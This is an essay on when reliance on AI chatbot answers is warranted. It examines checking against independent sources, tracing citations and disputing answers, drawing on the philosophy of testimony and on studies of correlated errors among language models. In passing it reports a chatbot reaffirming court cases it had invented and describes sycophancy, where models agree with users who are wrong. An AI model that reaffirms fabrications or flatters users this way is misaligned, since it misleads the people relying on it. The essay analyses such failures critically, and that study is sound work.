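# Checking, tracing and disputing AI answers as conditions of warranted reliance

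## What does it mean to make reliance on AI depend on checking?

Large language models are AI systems that write text in reply to questions. People now ask them questions they once took to a search engine, a reference book or a professional, and often accept the answers much as they would an expert's word. On one view, this reliance stays warranted only while users keep a practical way of testing the answers, whether by consulting an independent source, tracing a claim to its origin, or disputing an answer and getting it corrected. This view can mean quite different things, some much easier to defend than others.

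In philosophy, testimony means learning something from what others say rather than seeing it or working it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that you have good reason to believe a friend who is a reliable sports reporter and says your team won last night, but that this is much less clear when a stranger says the same. Some philosophers require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while others hold that we may presume what we hear is true unless something counts against it. It is disputed whether a chatbot's answer is testimony. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that there is such a gap because nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) classifies these beliefs as neither testimony-based nor instrument-based. People use the answers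 as testimony either way, so the question of whether their beliefs are warranted still arises.

Reliance is warranted when a person has adequate grounds for relying on the source, whether or not the particular answer turns out to be true. Someone who follows a careful pharmacist's advice has warrant even on the one day the pharmacist misreads a label, while someone who believes a chatbot because it writes fluently lacks warrant even if the answer is correct. Researchers can count cases of overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, but that count doesn't show whether people had good grounds for relying on the AI. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that one user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence and another because the interface encouraged them to defer. A tally of right and wrong acceptances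 would count both as successes.

### Where an answer comes from

Suppose an adult with a headache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is safe in a day. The chatbot answers that they can take one or two 500mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. The NHS, Britain's public health service, gives the same dosage on its page *Paracetamol for adults*.

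The chatbot may have produced this answer from training alone. In training, a developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, until it predicts text well. Information about paracetamol ends up spread across those numbers. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term for such information, parametric knowledge. Many pages may have contributed to the eight-tablet limit, but the parameters don't include a list of them, so the answer has no source that a reader could open.

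Alternatively, the system searches first. It turns the question into search queries, retrieves pages, and gives their text to the model with the question, so that the model can draw on the pages and link to them. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher's question about cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8 becomes the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the finished answer includes annotations, each with the address and title of a cited page and the character positions in the answer where the system used it. These positions mark text in the answer, not in the source, so a reader who opens the page still has to find the relevant sentence.

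Users do not always know in advance which kind of answer they will get. OpenAI says ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and a question about a long-established dose does not obviously fit that description. Users can also start a search manually.

A link may not lead to the place an answer came from. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers on getting models to produce text with evidence attached. They counted 126 approaches that draw on outside sources and only 25 that try to attribute text to what the model learned in training, most of which only evaluate how existing models behave. Of the approaches that use outside sources, 18% generate the answer first and then look for a supporting page. A page found that way can be good evidence for the claim, but the claim did not come from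 it.

### Three ways of re-checking a dose

The user with the headache can read the leaflet in the packet or ask a pharmacist, as the NHS page also recommends. Both are independent sources, meaning that their errors have different causes from the chatbot's. If the chatbot garbled the number, that mistake would not carry over to the leaflet. This check works whether the answer came from training or from retrieved pages, and it tests the claim itself.

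Tracing is narrower. The user follows the link and looks for citation support, which means that the page says what the answer says. Here the NHS page does give the eight-tablet limit, for 500mg tablets. It also gives a limit of four for 1g tablets, so a person who takes eight of those in a day takes double the maximum. People under 50kg may need a lower dose, and the page warns against combining paracetamol with cold remedies that contain it. An answer that left all this out would have full citation support and would still be dangerous for some readers. A more persistent user could also look into the page's provenance, the record of who made it, where its content came from and how it has changed. The NHS last reviewed the page on 24 March 2026. But if the page is wrong, an answer that reports it accurately is wrong too, and tracing finds the error only if it reaches the point where the error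 came in.

The remaining option is to dispute the answer, for example by typing that the packet says 1g and seeing whether the limit drops to four tablets. A text box alone doesn't provide contestability, which is the practical ability to challenge an answer and have it corrected if the challenge is sound. Unsound challenges also have to fail. Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which is known as sycophancy. If a model would agree just as readily to twelve tablets, the user can't use its agreement to check the answer.

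### What the claim could require

Each of these is a re-check route, and the claim is that warranted reliance depends on having one. It leaves open whether the checking must actually happen or only be possible. If possibility is enough, a user who never opens the NHS page is still warranted in relying on the answer, so long as the link works. A defender of the claim then has to explain how an unused link supplies grounds for belief. Perhaps other people use it and would have exposed a bad answer, or perhaps this user would have clicked it if anything had looked odd. If the checking must happen, then by the time the user has read the leaflet, they are relying on the leaflet and using the chatbot only as a source of suggestions. Taken strictly, this version leaves almost no reliance on the chatbot to be warranted.

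The strict version requires the user to actually check each answer. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) include such a rule, obliging the user to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it and not to treat it as a sole source of truth. This contract term allocates responsibility, but it is not evidence that anyone checks every answer or that warrant requires it. Few people could follow such a rule with human speakers either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that most of us lack the time and resources to confirm what we hear about history or medicine.

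A looser version lets someone else do the checking, and lets them check the system instead of the answer. Pharmacists could put a few hundred dose questions to a chatbot and publish the error rate, which would give users the kind of grounds they have for trusting a kitchen thermometer. How well this supports relying on a particular answer depends on how consistently the system performs. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* reports a test of that sort with data from real elderly patients, in which quality scores ranged from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot. Answers also varied with the language of the question, and they got worse as kidney function fell and the number of medicines rose. A good average score would therefore give the least support for relying on answers about patients with poor kidney function and many medicines, who have the most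 reason to ask.

Checking may also be either helpful or necessary for warranted reliance. On the weaker reading, ways to re-check an answer give a user better grounds for relying on it, but a long record of accuracy might serve equally well. On the stronger reading, reliance is warranted only if the user has a way to re-check the answer. Experiments can show that checking catches errors, which supports the weaker reading, but they cannot settle the stronger one, because it is a claim about what counts as adequate grounds.

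Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, give an account of warrant that does not include a re-check route. They study recommendations between two options where no right answer is available for comparison. They ask the model the same question repeatedly, reword it and reorder the options, then make the situation more specific, and then broaden or shift it. The more of these changes a recommendation stays the same through, the higher its grade, from no warrant to strong warrant. In all seven models, higher grades went with greater agreement among independent human judges, significantly so in six. The method can miss a wrong drug dose, because a model that learned the wrong number may repeat it consistently. Where no leaflet exists, however, stability may be among the few grounds for relying on an answer, and if it is ever adequate, re-check routes are not necessary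 for every kind of AI output.

### Epistemic access as one condition of three

Karnatak and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, gave the fullest recent statement of the necessary-condition reading in August 2026. They ask what a system must provide at the moment of use for a particular user to have adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, verify it, contest it or not use it. They presuppose accuracy and add three conditions. They start from a common view in the philosophy of testimony, that a trustworthy speaker is both competent and responsive to the people who depend on them. They derive the first condition, "epistemic humility", from competence. It requires the system to make the limits of its reliability visible. They derive the other two, "epistemic access" and "resistance to epistemic injustice", from responsiveness.

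Karnatak and colleagues define access, the condition that concerns checking, as the user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. They divide it into three properties. Verifiable claim-evidence linkage means the user can determine whether the cited page supports the specific claim. Inspectable retrieval means the user can see why the system selected that page and whether it passed over another that disagrees. They understand contestability much as described above. A citation alone does not secure access. In their example, a legal research tool cites a real judgment for a proposition the judgment does not support, and the lawyer has to read it, decide whether the passage is binding, and find out whether it is still good law. The lawyer can check the citation in principle, but doing so is burdensome, and access depends on what users can do in practice.

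This is stricter in one respect than the general claim, under which any one of the re-check routes was enough, because tracing and disputing must both be available. The independent source appears under humility rather than access. Humility requires the system to tell users what to do about a limitation, for instance by sending them to an authoritative reference, and to keep the warning in place over several turns of conversation. *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, illustrates both requirements. Two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The original output carried no warning, and when one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT reaffirmed that they were.

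To resist epistemic injustice, a system must give people equal credibility whatever their names or other identity signals, and must take seriously the need for guidance among users without professional standing. Karnatak and colleagues draw on IatroBench, a medical benchmark that presented the same clinical facts once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. In its motivating example, a psychiatrist received detailed guidance on reducing a medication dose safely, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral. The patient has almost nothing to check, because the response does not show what was withheld or why.

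On this account, none of the three conditions (access, humility and resistance) can make up for another. Without access, a system may state its limits and respect its users but give them no way to examine what it tells them. Without humility, users can inspect everything, but the answers sound more confident than the evidence supports, so users have little reason to check. Without resistance, a system may give clear warnings and good links but still rely on sources that leave out what some communities know. Each condition therefore has its own threshold, which rises with the stakes, and a high average across the three does not show that reliance is warranted. The checkable share, meaning the proportion of AI answers that users could check under a stated definition, would not show this either, because it would measure access at most.

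The argument shows that each missing condition leaves a defect which the other two cannot repair. The further claim that this defect removes warrant altogether depends on the thresholds. Karnatak and colleagues leave those to judgement in context and describe the framework as normative, without a scoring method, so it is hard to name an observation that would count against it as a whole. The psychiatrist in the IatroBench example is also a difficult case for the framework. If the guidance was accurate, properly hedged and open to inspection, the psychiatrist seems to have had adequate grounds for using it, however badly the patient fared. The patient was wronged, but that seems to be a different complaint from the psychiatrist lacking warrant.

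Access works better as a condition, partly because its supporters have said what would satisfy it. Karnatak and colleagues would say a legal tool meets the condition if it consistently supports each consequential proposition, representative lawyers successfully verify its answers in a realistic time, and it has a working channel for corrections. Occasional errors would not then count as failure. Much of this evidence is about the system and comes from other people's attempts to check it, so even a condition framed around one user and one output relies on checking done by others.

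In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proposed building more of the checking into the environment where information circulates. Their proposal is meant for a future in which AI agents gather and publish information with little supervision. Each agent would carry a cryptographic credential identifying, for example, its owner and model version, and signed provenance chains would record who made a piece of content and with what technology. They also suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain as a reference for what is true. Users would then still have an independent source even if AI-written text filled the places where they now look for one. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the provenance metadata that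 lets a reader trace a claim can also be used to surveil its author.

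## Is a belief taken from an AI justified if its holder cannot check it?

People believe many things they cannot check because others have told them so, and most philosophers think that many of these beliefs are justified, that is, held on adequate grounds. This is awkward for the stronger reading of the claim, on which nobody is warranted in relying on an AI answer without a way to re-check it. Its defenders must either reject much of what people ordinarily count as knowledge or explain why a chatbot's answer needs a check that a doctor's advice does not.

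### Experts one cannot check

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that it is often rational to rely on experts one cannot check. Suppose a researcher has evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and a smoker has none. The smoker may still have good reasons to believe that the researcher has good reasons for the claim. Hardwig thinks this makes the smoker's belief rational, even if the smoker could never do the research, judge its quality or follow it. The smoker's reasons concern the researcher, in particular whether the researcher has done the necessary inquiry, and do not strengthen the case that smoking causes cancer.

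Hardwig argues that rejecting beliefs people take from others and cannot check would be worse than accepting them. If such beliefs were irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested opinions. Scientists also rely on one another in this way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

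Checking an expert also achieves less than it seems to. A patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but is then relying on more experts. A layperson can raise an objection, but only people with the relevant training can tell whether it is a good one, so the layperson may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems right. A user who disputes an AI's answer faces the same difficulty, because they may be no better able to judge the reply than the original answer. Hardwig does allow laypeople to refuse to defer when they have reason to think that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues.

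On Hardwig's argument, a chatbot's user need not check a claim but does need good reasons to trust its source. Pharmacologists and regulators, not the chatbot, did the inquiry behind the eight-tablet limit for paracetamol, so the user needs reason to think their result reached the answer unaltered. Hardwig allows for intermediaries, such as a family doctor who vouches for a cardiologist, but each of them has good reasons to believe the next person in the chain. A chatbot may pass on the right number without such reasons.

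### Believing what one is told by default

Anti-reductionists about testimony ask less of the hearer than Hardwig does. Tyler Burge proposed in 1993 that people are entitled to accept what someone presents to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reasons to reject it. C. A. J. Coady had defended a similar default in *Testimony* (1992). He argued that nobody has made enough first-hand observations to establish that testimony is generally reliable, so hearers who had to establish this first could never start relying on it. Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), is not sure that such evidence is out of reach. A small child can see that a parent who talks about the cat is looking at it, and may gather from many such cases that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. Whatever this evidence shows about people, it doesn't extend to chatbots, because the child has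 never seen a chatbot observe what it describes.

Burge's own defence of the default is more ambitious. As Graham (2016) reconstructs it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and rationality is a sign of truth, because rational beings have perception, memory and reasoning, which mostly give them true beliefs. The argument has an obvious gap, since lying can be perfectly rational. Burge answers that reason has the function of presenting the truth regardless of anyone's private interests. Liars fall short of full rationality in that respect, and hearers may presume that a speaker is not lying until something suggests otherwise. The argument is meant to hold for any rational source, which Graham notes could be a Martian or an intelligent blob.

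Graham accepts the default but not this defence of it. Having a function does not guarantee performing it reliably. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, and hardly any do. Also, much of what people tell each other comes from perception, and Burge later gave up the view that perception must be reliable even in normal conditions. Finally, reasoning one's way to the truth is different from telling it to others.

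With a chatbot, the argument meets a problem at an earlier step. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) identifies two default entitlements in Burge's case, one to rely on one's own understanding of the message and one to rely on the rationality of its source. A user who understands the eight-tablet answer has the first. The second is doubtful, because a model trained to predict human text could produce intelligible sentences whether or not it is rational. A model can also combine pieces of several accurate sentences into a false one that no rational person ever asserted, which weakens the reply that its sentences still point back to the rational people who wrote the training text.

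Burge's account also ties the entitlement to normal conditions, which Graham takes to be those in which people evolved and learned to understand speech. Hearers keep the entitlement when conditions change if they have no reason to suspect the change. So a person fooled by a chatbot posing as a human would keep it, but a person who knows they are talking to a chatbot has at least some reason to ask whether it still applies.

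Evidence about the source can still defeat the entitlement. Goldman imagines someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. Believing the stranger seems reasonable until the listener opens their eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. Learning that chatbots sometimes invent court cases gives users similar but less decisive evidence, since a chatbot with that fault may still be right about most things. Burge and Coady's arguments are therefore most useful to people who know little about how these systems fail. Users who know more also need a reason to trust the answers despite their doubts.

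### Monitoring the speaker

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, denies that hearers have a general right to believe a speaker without assessing them, and calls such a right a charter for the gullible. Fricker's position is a modest form of reductionism, the view that testimony needs support from other kinds of evidence. Fricker agrees with Coady that nobody could show testimony in general to be reliable without relying on testimony, but argues that hearers only need evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy on a particular occasion. A trustworthy speaker is sincere and competent, where being competent means that if they sincerely said this, it would be true.

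The assessment Fricker requires is fairly light. Hearers must be alert enough that they would notice and respond to any signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, but they need not vet speakers thoroughly, and much of this monitoring can happen without conscious thought. They may take a speaker to be sincere unless they pick up signs of insincerity. Because they monitor the speaker, they can meet Fricker's requirement without consulting a second source about the claim.

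Chatbot users, however, have little to monitor. Fricker thinks that tone and manner often betray a liar, but that honest mistakes are harder to detect, and that a hearer usually has to know something about the speaker's abilities to judge competence. A chatbot's errors are like honest mistakes, since it states a wrong dose in the same tone as a right one. Fricker also thinks it better to understand why a speaker said something than to count how often they have been right. Users can't easily explain a chatbot's answer by its beliefs and motives, so they have to rely on how often it has been right. If Fricker is right about what hearers must do, test results and ways to re-check answers have to provide much of the evidence that listeners get in conversation by watching and hearing the speaker.

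The machine may also take over part of this monitoring. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that when people cannot verify a claim directly, the speaker's identity, their position and what they stand to lose by making it are real evidence. A chatbot that condenses several pages into one answer can weigh such facts for the user, by standards the user does not see. Loi reports a preregistered experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument a mean rating of 0.359 when the label named the antiwar group CODEPINK as its source, and 0.639 when it named the College Republicans. The same two labels made almost no difference to the model's rating of a civil-rights argument. Some sensitivity to sources may be reasonable, but a user who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model weighed them well.

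Fricker's requirement faces problems with human speakers too. Michaelian (2010) argues from research on lie detection that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. *Against Credibility* (2012) similarly concludes that the requirement is untenable given the evidence on how speakers and hearers interact. If people monitor badly and still learn from each other, monitoring can't be what justifies their beliefs. But poor lie detection is mainly evidence against judging sincerity from someone's manner, and less so against judging competence from a track record, which is the part of Fricker's view that applies to chatbots.

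### Whether reliability is enough

Reliabilists think the hearer need not assess anything. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024) sets out Alvin Goldman's version, on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know that it does. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) discusses an extension by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who hold that scientists may rely on a simulation whose workings nobody can follow if it consistently gives reliable results. Evidence of its reliability can come from validation, robustness tests, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. By this standard, a user with a sufficiently accurate chatbot could be justified in believing the eight-tablet answer without a leaflet, a link or anyone to ask.

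This is the most direct challenge to the stronger reading, but it depends on how one describes the process. "Asking a chatbot about medicines" and "asking this chatbot about a patient with poor kidney function" may have very different success rates, as the test of renal dosing described earlier suggests. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. It arises for every form of reliabilism and is acute for a system that answers every kind of question in the same confident tone. Judging whether the user's belief is justified requires deciding which other questions to group with the user's when measuring the chatbot's reliability.

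Even a settled success rate may be of no use to a person who can't discover it. Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) starts from people's need for good informants. A good informant is likely to be right about the question at hand, and the inquirer must be able to recognise this. Suppose two chatbots look alike and write equally well, but one gets 99% of dose questions right and the other 60%. A reliabilist can say that only users of the first have justified beliefs, but that doesn't help someone choose between the chatbots. They need a detectable sign that goes with being right, such as a published test result.

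On Craig's view, a person can know something even if some inquirers cannot recognise that person as reliable. The requirement to recognise a source as reliable comes from the inquirer's situation, so it is relevant to what entitles a user to rely on an AI's answer. It supports a need for public evidence of chatbots' reliability, but it does not show that users must be able to re-check each answer, since a trustworthy sign of accuracy would meet it.

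### When other people do the checking

Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has argued that individuals can depend on checking done by others. Koskinen quotes his description of a "wide network of people who 'police' our epistemic communities", which in science includes reviewers and critics. Goldberg also argues that small children's trust is safer than their own judgement would make it, because although they believe nearly everything they hear, they mostly hear it near adults who would correct a falsehood.

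People who cannot check a medicine leaflet themselves are protected by its other readers, because everyone who buys the packet gets the same text. If the dose were wrong, a pharmacist would probably notice, and the correction would also reach people who had never questioned it. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, perhaps drawing on an earlier conversation about their weight or other medicines. Usually nobody else sees that answer, so a lack of complaints gives the user no reason to think it is correct.

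Other people's checking can stand in for the user's only if testers try questions like the user's, with similar wording and personal details, on the user's version of the model, and someone acts on the errors they find. This is possible for faults in the model itself, because its many users share them, but much harder for faults that appear only in combination with one person's history. An update can also make earlier testing out of date without the user knowing.

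Boaz Miller and Isaac Record examined a similar problem with personalised search in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* (2013). A search engine that filters results by undisclosed methods can leave people with biased or incomplete information and no way to tell. Miller and Record argue that beliefs formed from such results are less justified than they would be if the searcher learned how the filtering worked or consulted additional sources. Searchers may therefore have a responsibility to do one or the other, depending on the stakes and the tools they have.

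The argument applies more strongly to chatbots, because a search page shows at least some of the competing results, whereas a chatbot may give only one answer. But Miller and Record's conclusion is about degrees of justification. A belief may already be good enough to act on even if another source would improve it, and a duty that depends on the available tools cannot require a source that does not exist. Their argument therefore supports the weaker reading, that ways to re-check an answer improve a user's grounds, better than it supports the stronger one.

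### The regress objection

Someone who checks a chatbot's answer about a medicine's maximum dose against the leaflet is relying on the word of whoever wrote the leaflet. If the chatbot's answer needs a check because it is testimony, so does the leaflet. A pharmacist who confirms the leaflet learned the limit from teachers and reference books, which would need checks too. Few users could end the series by running a clinical trial. The others must keep checking forever, return to a source they have already used, or accept a source without a check. If they may accept the pharmacist's word unchecked, a defender of the checking requirement has to explain why they could not accept the chatbot's.

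*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular form of this problem in the design of AI systems that detect misinformation. Designers cannot know that a system has picked out real misinformation unless they know its selection process is reliable, and they cannot know the process is reliable unless they know that what it picked out is misinformation. If they appeal to expert consensus, they face the same difficulty in choosing the experts. The paper proposes having many human intermediaries who pass on knowledge and contest one another, with no final checker. This could expose more errors than a single authority would, but the proposal does not explain why anyone would be justified in believing the first intermediary they meet.

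The objection defeats any rule that all testimony needs a completed check, but it is weaker against a rule that a check must be available. Nobody has to finish an endless series of checks if most of them only need to be possible, and sources with different causes of error can support one another without any of them having to be justified first. This still doesn't explain where the initial justification comes from. Burge would say it comes from the default entitlement, and reliabilists would say it comes from the accuracy of the source.

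A defender can also limit the rule to AI. The user could then reasonably stop checking at the leaflet, because a manufacturer answers for it, a regulator has reviewed it and many people have read it. The whole argument would then depend on whether chatbots lack this kind of support, and a chatbot with enough testing and accountability might have it too.

### Trust as not checking

Another objection is that checking is incompatible with trust. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which people can have towards objects as well as people. A climber who trusts a rope does not keep wondering whether it will hold. Much of the value of a trusted source comes from freeing people's attention, and people who looked up everything their chatbot told them would save little effort by asking it. On this view, requiring people to check answers can make their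 reliance warranted, but that reliance is no longer trust.

A climber's unquestioning attitude towards a rope on the rock face is reasonable partly because the climber has inspected it, usually before leaving the ground. Similarly, Koskinen says that scientists must not take such an attitude towards an instrument without good reasons. Researchers accept most of their colleagues' results without repeating the work, but they expect those colleagues to keep records that would let other experts check it if necessary. So trust can consist partly in not checking now and still depend on a check that someone made earlier or could make later.

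The objection may also be weaker for machines than for people. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by noting that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. Checking up on a friend can hurt the friend and damage the friendship. A user who looks up a chatbot's answer risks no comparable damage, and warranted reliance does not require the kind of trust that can be betrayed. The remaining objection is that checking takes time and attention, which counts against checking every answer but hardly against being able to check one.

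### What is supposed to be different about AI

Koskinen gives the fullest argument that dependence on AI differs from dependence on experts. Many philosophers of science hold that scientists who cannot check each other's work must be able to trust one another in a moral sense. They count on colleagues to be honest and careful, and can hold them responsible if they are not. This view also covers complicated instruments, because a biologist who does not understand a microscope can trust its designers, who do understand it and can answer for it.

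Many AI systems break this arrangement because nobody fully understands how they reach their results. Koskinen borrows the idea of essential epistemic opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is essentially opaque if people, given their limited minds, cannot know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. One of Koskinen's examples is a small printed patch that made image classifiers label any scene containing it as a toaster. Its designers had an idea of why it worked, but the reason was not entirely clear. When scientists rely on such a system, no accountable person understands its workings and could take full responsibility for them.

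Koskinen also considers treating the scientist and the AI system as a single extended agent. Some versions of this idea require the human to monitor the whole process, which the system's opacity prevents. Andy Clark's version drops the requirement because, he argues, people do not monitor their own memory either. Koskinen replies that scientists do not accept a claim merely because it came from somebody's memory, and that its justification has to be public so that others can examine it.

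Accountability may not require full understanding. Researchers still dispute how paracetamol relieves pain, yet manufacturers and regulators answer for its safety on the basis of trials and long use. A developer could in principle answer for a chatbot on the basis of testing. Koskinen's point about public justification is harder to dismiss, and it helps show when being able to re-check an answer matters. Koskinen sees no problem with using an opaque system to come up with a hypothesis if people then justify it separately. A user who gets a dose from a chatbot meets this condition by consulting the published basis for that dose, but cannot meet it when the only support for an answer is that the model produced it.

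Hila argues that the difference is the model's lack of reflective knowledge, which requires access to the reasons that make a belief well founded. A mathematician who has followed a proof has this kind of knowledge of its conclusion, while an engineer who uses the theorem may only know that it comes from a reliable source. In Hila's view, language models are at best like the engineer. They transmit information whose basis humans have already established, but they cannot evaluate that basis. This description fits a drug dose better than a new proof, because no human had worked through the proof beforehand.

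A belief is not unjustified merely because the source that passed it on does not reflect on it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagined a schoolteacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from good sources, and the pupils still seem to learn that it is true. Their learning depends on the teacher passing the material on faithfully. Hila notes that language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, and that some researchers think this is impossible to eliminate. Tracing an answer to its source is a direct way to check for such falsehoods.

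Hila places justification partly in the community, because people with limited time must leave most reasoning to others. Individuals have a duty to apply the highest standards in their own field of work and to keep evaluating the sources they use outside it. A pharmacist should therefore understand the basis of a dose, while a customer needs only to make some assessment of the source. Hila mainly fears that reliable chatbots will discourage people from working through the evidence in their own fields. If enough pharmacists stopped doing so, the models would have less sound reasoning to transmit. Society therefore has a reason to keep people checking even where an individual user would be justified in not doing so.

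### Which versions of the claim survive

The strict version, which requires users to check every answer themselves, fails. Hardwig's argument already counts against it for human experts, and because of the regress, nobody could meet it for testimony in general. If the demand is only that a way to check be available, it can survive the regress and the objection from trust. It is still not necessary for justified belief on Burge's and Coady's views, which require only the absence of good reasons for doubt. Reliabilists would not require it either, since they would accept an accurate source that nobody could check. The weaker reading holds up against these views because a second source can improve a belief that was already justified.

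The version in which other people check the system is easier to defend. Their checks can give users the reasons to trust a source that Hardwig requires, and the recognisable sign of accuracy that Craig proposes. They can also supply the evidence of competence that Fricker's hearers would otherwise have to gather from the conversation. Koskinen adds that somebody should be answerable for the results. Reliabilists can deny that users need to know about the testing, but they still need testing to find out which chatbots are reliable.

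Even when a system has been tested, some of its answers need to be checked individually. Good average accuracy may not apply to an unusual patient, and it doesn't resolve a user's doubt about an answer that looks odd. In such cases the user needs a pharmacist, or some other source that could show the answer to be wrong, and should leave the question open if there isn't one.

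## When is a second source independent of the AI's answer?

Agreement between two sources is good evidence only if they tend to be wrong on different occasions. If a pharmacist agrees with a chatbot about a dose, the answer is more likely to be right. Agreement from a second chatbot may be much weaker evidence, because the two chatbots may make the same mistakes.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two sources each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so the sources agree on 82% of questions. When they agree, they are right 81 times out of 82, or 98.8% of the time.

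Now suppose the second source copies the first source half the time and otherwise works independently. When it copies, both are right on 90% of questions and both are wrong on 10%. Across copied and independent answers together, both are right on 85.5% of questions and both are wrong on 5.5%, so when they agree, they are right 94.0% of the time. If the second source always copies, they are right 90% of the time, the same as the first source alone.

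| Second source | How often the two agree | How often an agreed answer is right | Share of the first source's errors that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 98.8% | 90% |
| Copies half the time | 91% | 94.0% | 45% |
| Always copies | 100% | 90% | 0% |

Copying makes agreement between sources more common and less informative. It also leaves the user with fewer disagreements, which are a reason to look further even though they don't show which of two equally good sources is right.

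Independence can make up for a lot of inaccuracy in a second source. If an independent source that is right only 60% of the time agrees with the AI, the probability that their shared answer is correct rises to 93.1%. Agreement from a source that is right 90% of the time but copies the AI's answer half the time raises it only slightly more.

Two sources can also make the same error without one copying the other, for instance because both relied on the same textbook or because the question is misleading. Whether a source is independent therefore depends on which error is being checked for. If a chatbot takes a dose from a medicine leaflet, checking the leaflet can show whether the chatbot garbled the dose, but not whether the leaflet misprinted it.

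### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

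Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company and design. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection between them. Some of the matching may come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common, because a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as machines. Matching more often than random picking would produce is therefore weak evidence of a link between models. Whatever the cause, a user who sees two models give the same wrong answer gets no warning that it is wrong.

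A newer experiment is closer to the yes/no calculation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. In the calculation above, the source that copies half the time has an error correlation of 0.5. By the same arithmetic, if two of these models are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, an answer they agree on is right about 94.9% of the time. With independent errors, it would be right 99.2% of the time.

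Choosing leading models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Errors correlated at 0.42 on average between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation fell to 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). That makes small models useful as a second opinion, but they are also wrong more often. A vote among six leading and five small models was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

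Hossain and colleagues also convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. They created ten judges by giving each of five small models two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT, Claude and Grok together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

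Faulty labels could exaggerate these correlations. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error, and this matters most for models that rarely err. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation barely changed. But they report this test for the ten weaker judges, and random flips may not resemble real labelling mistakes.

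Shared errors can make a vote less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

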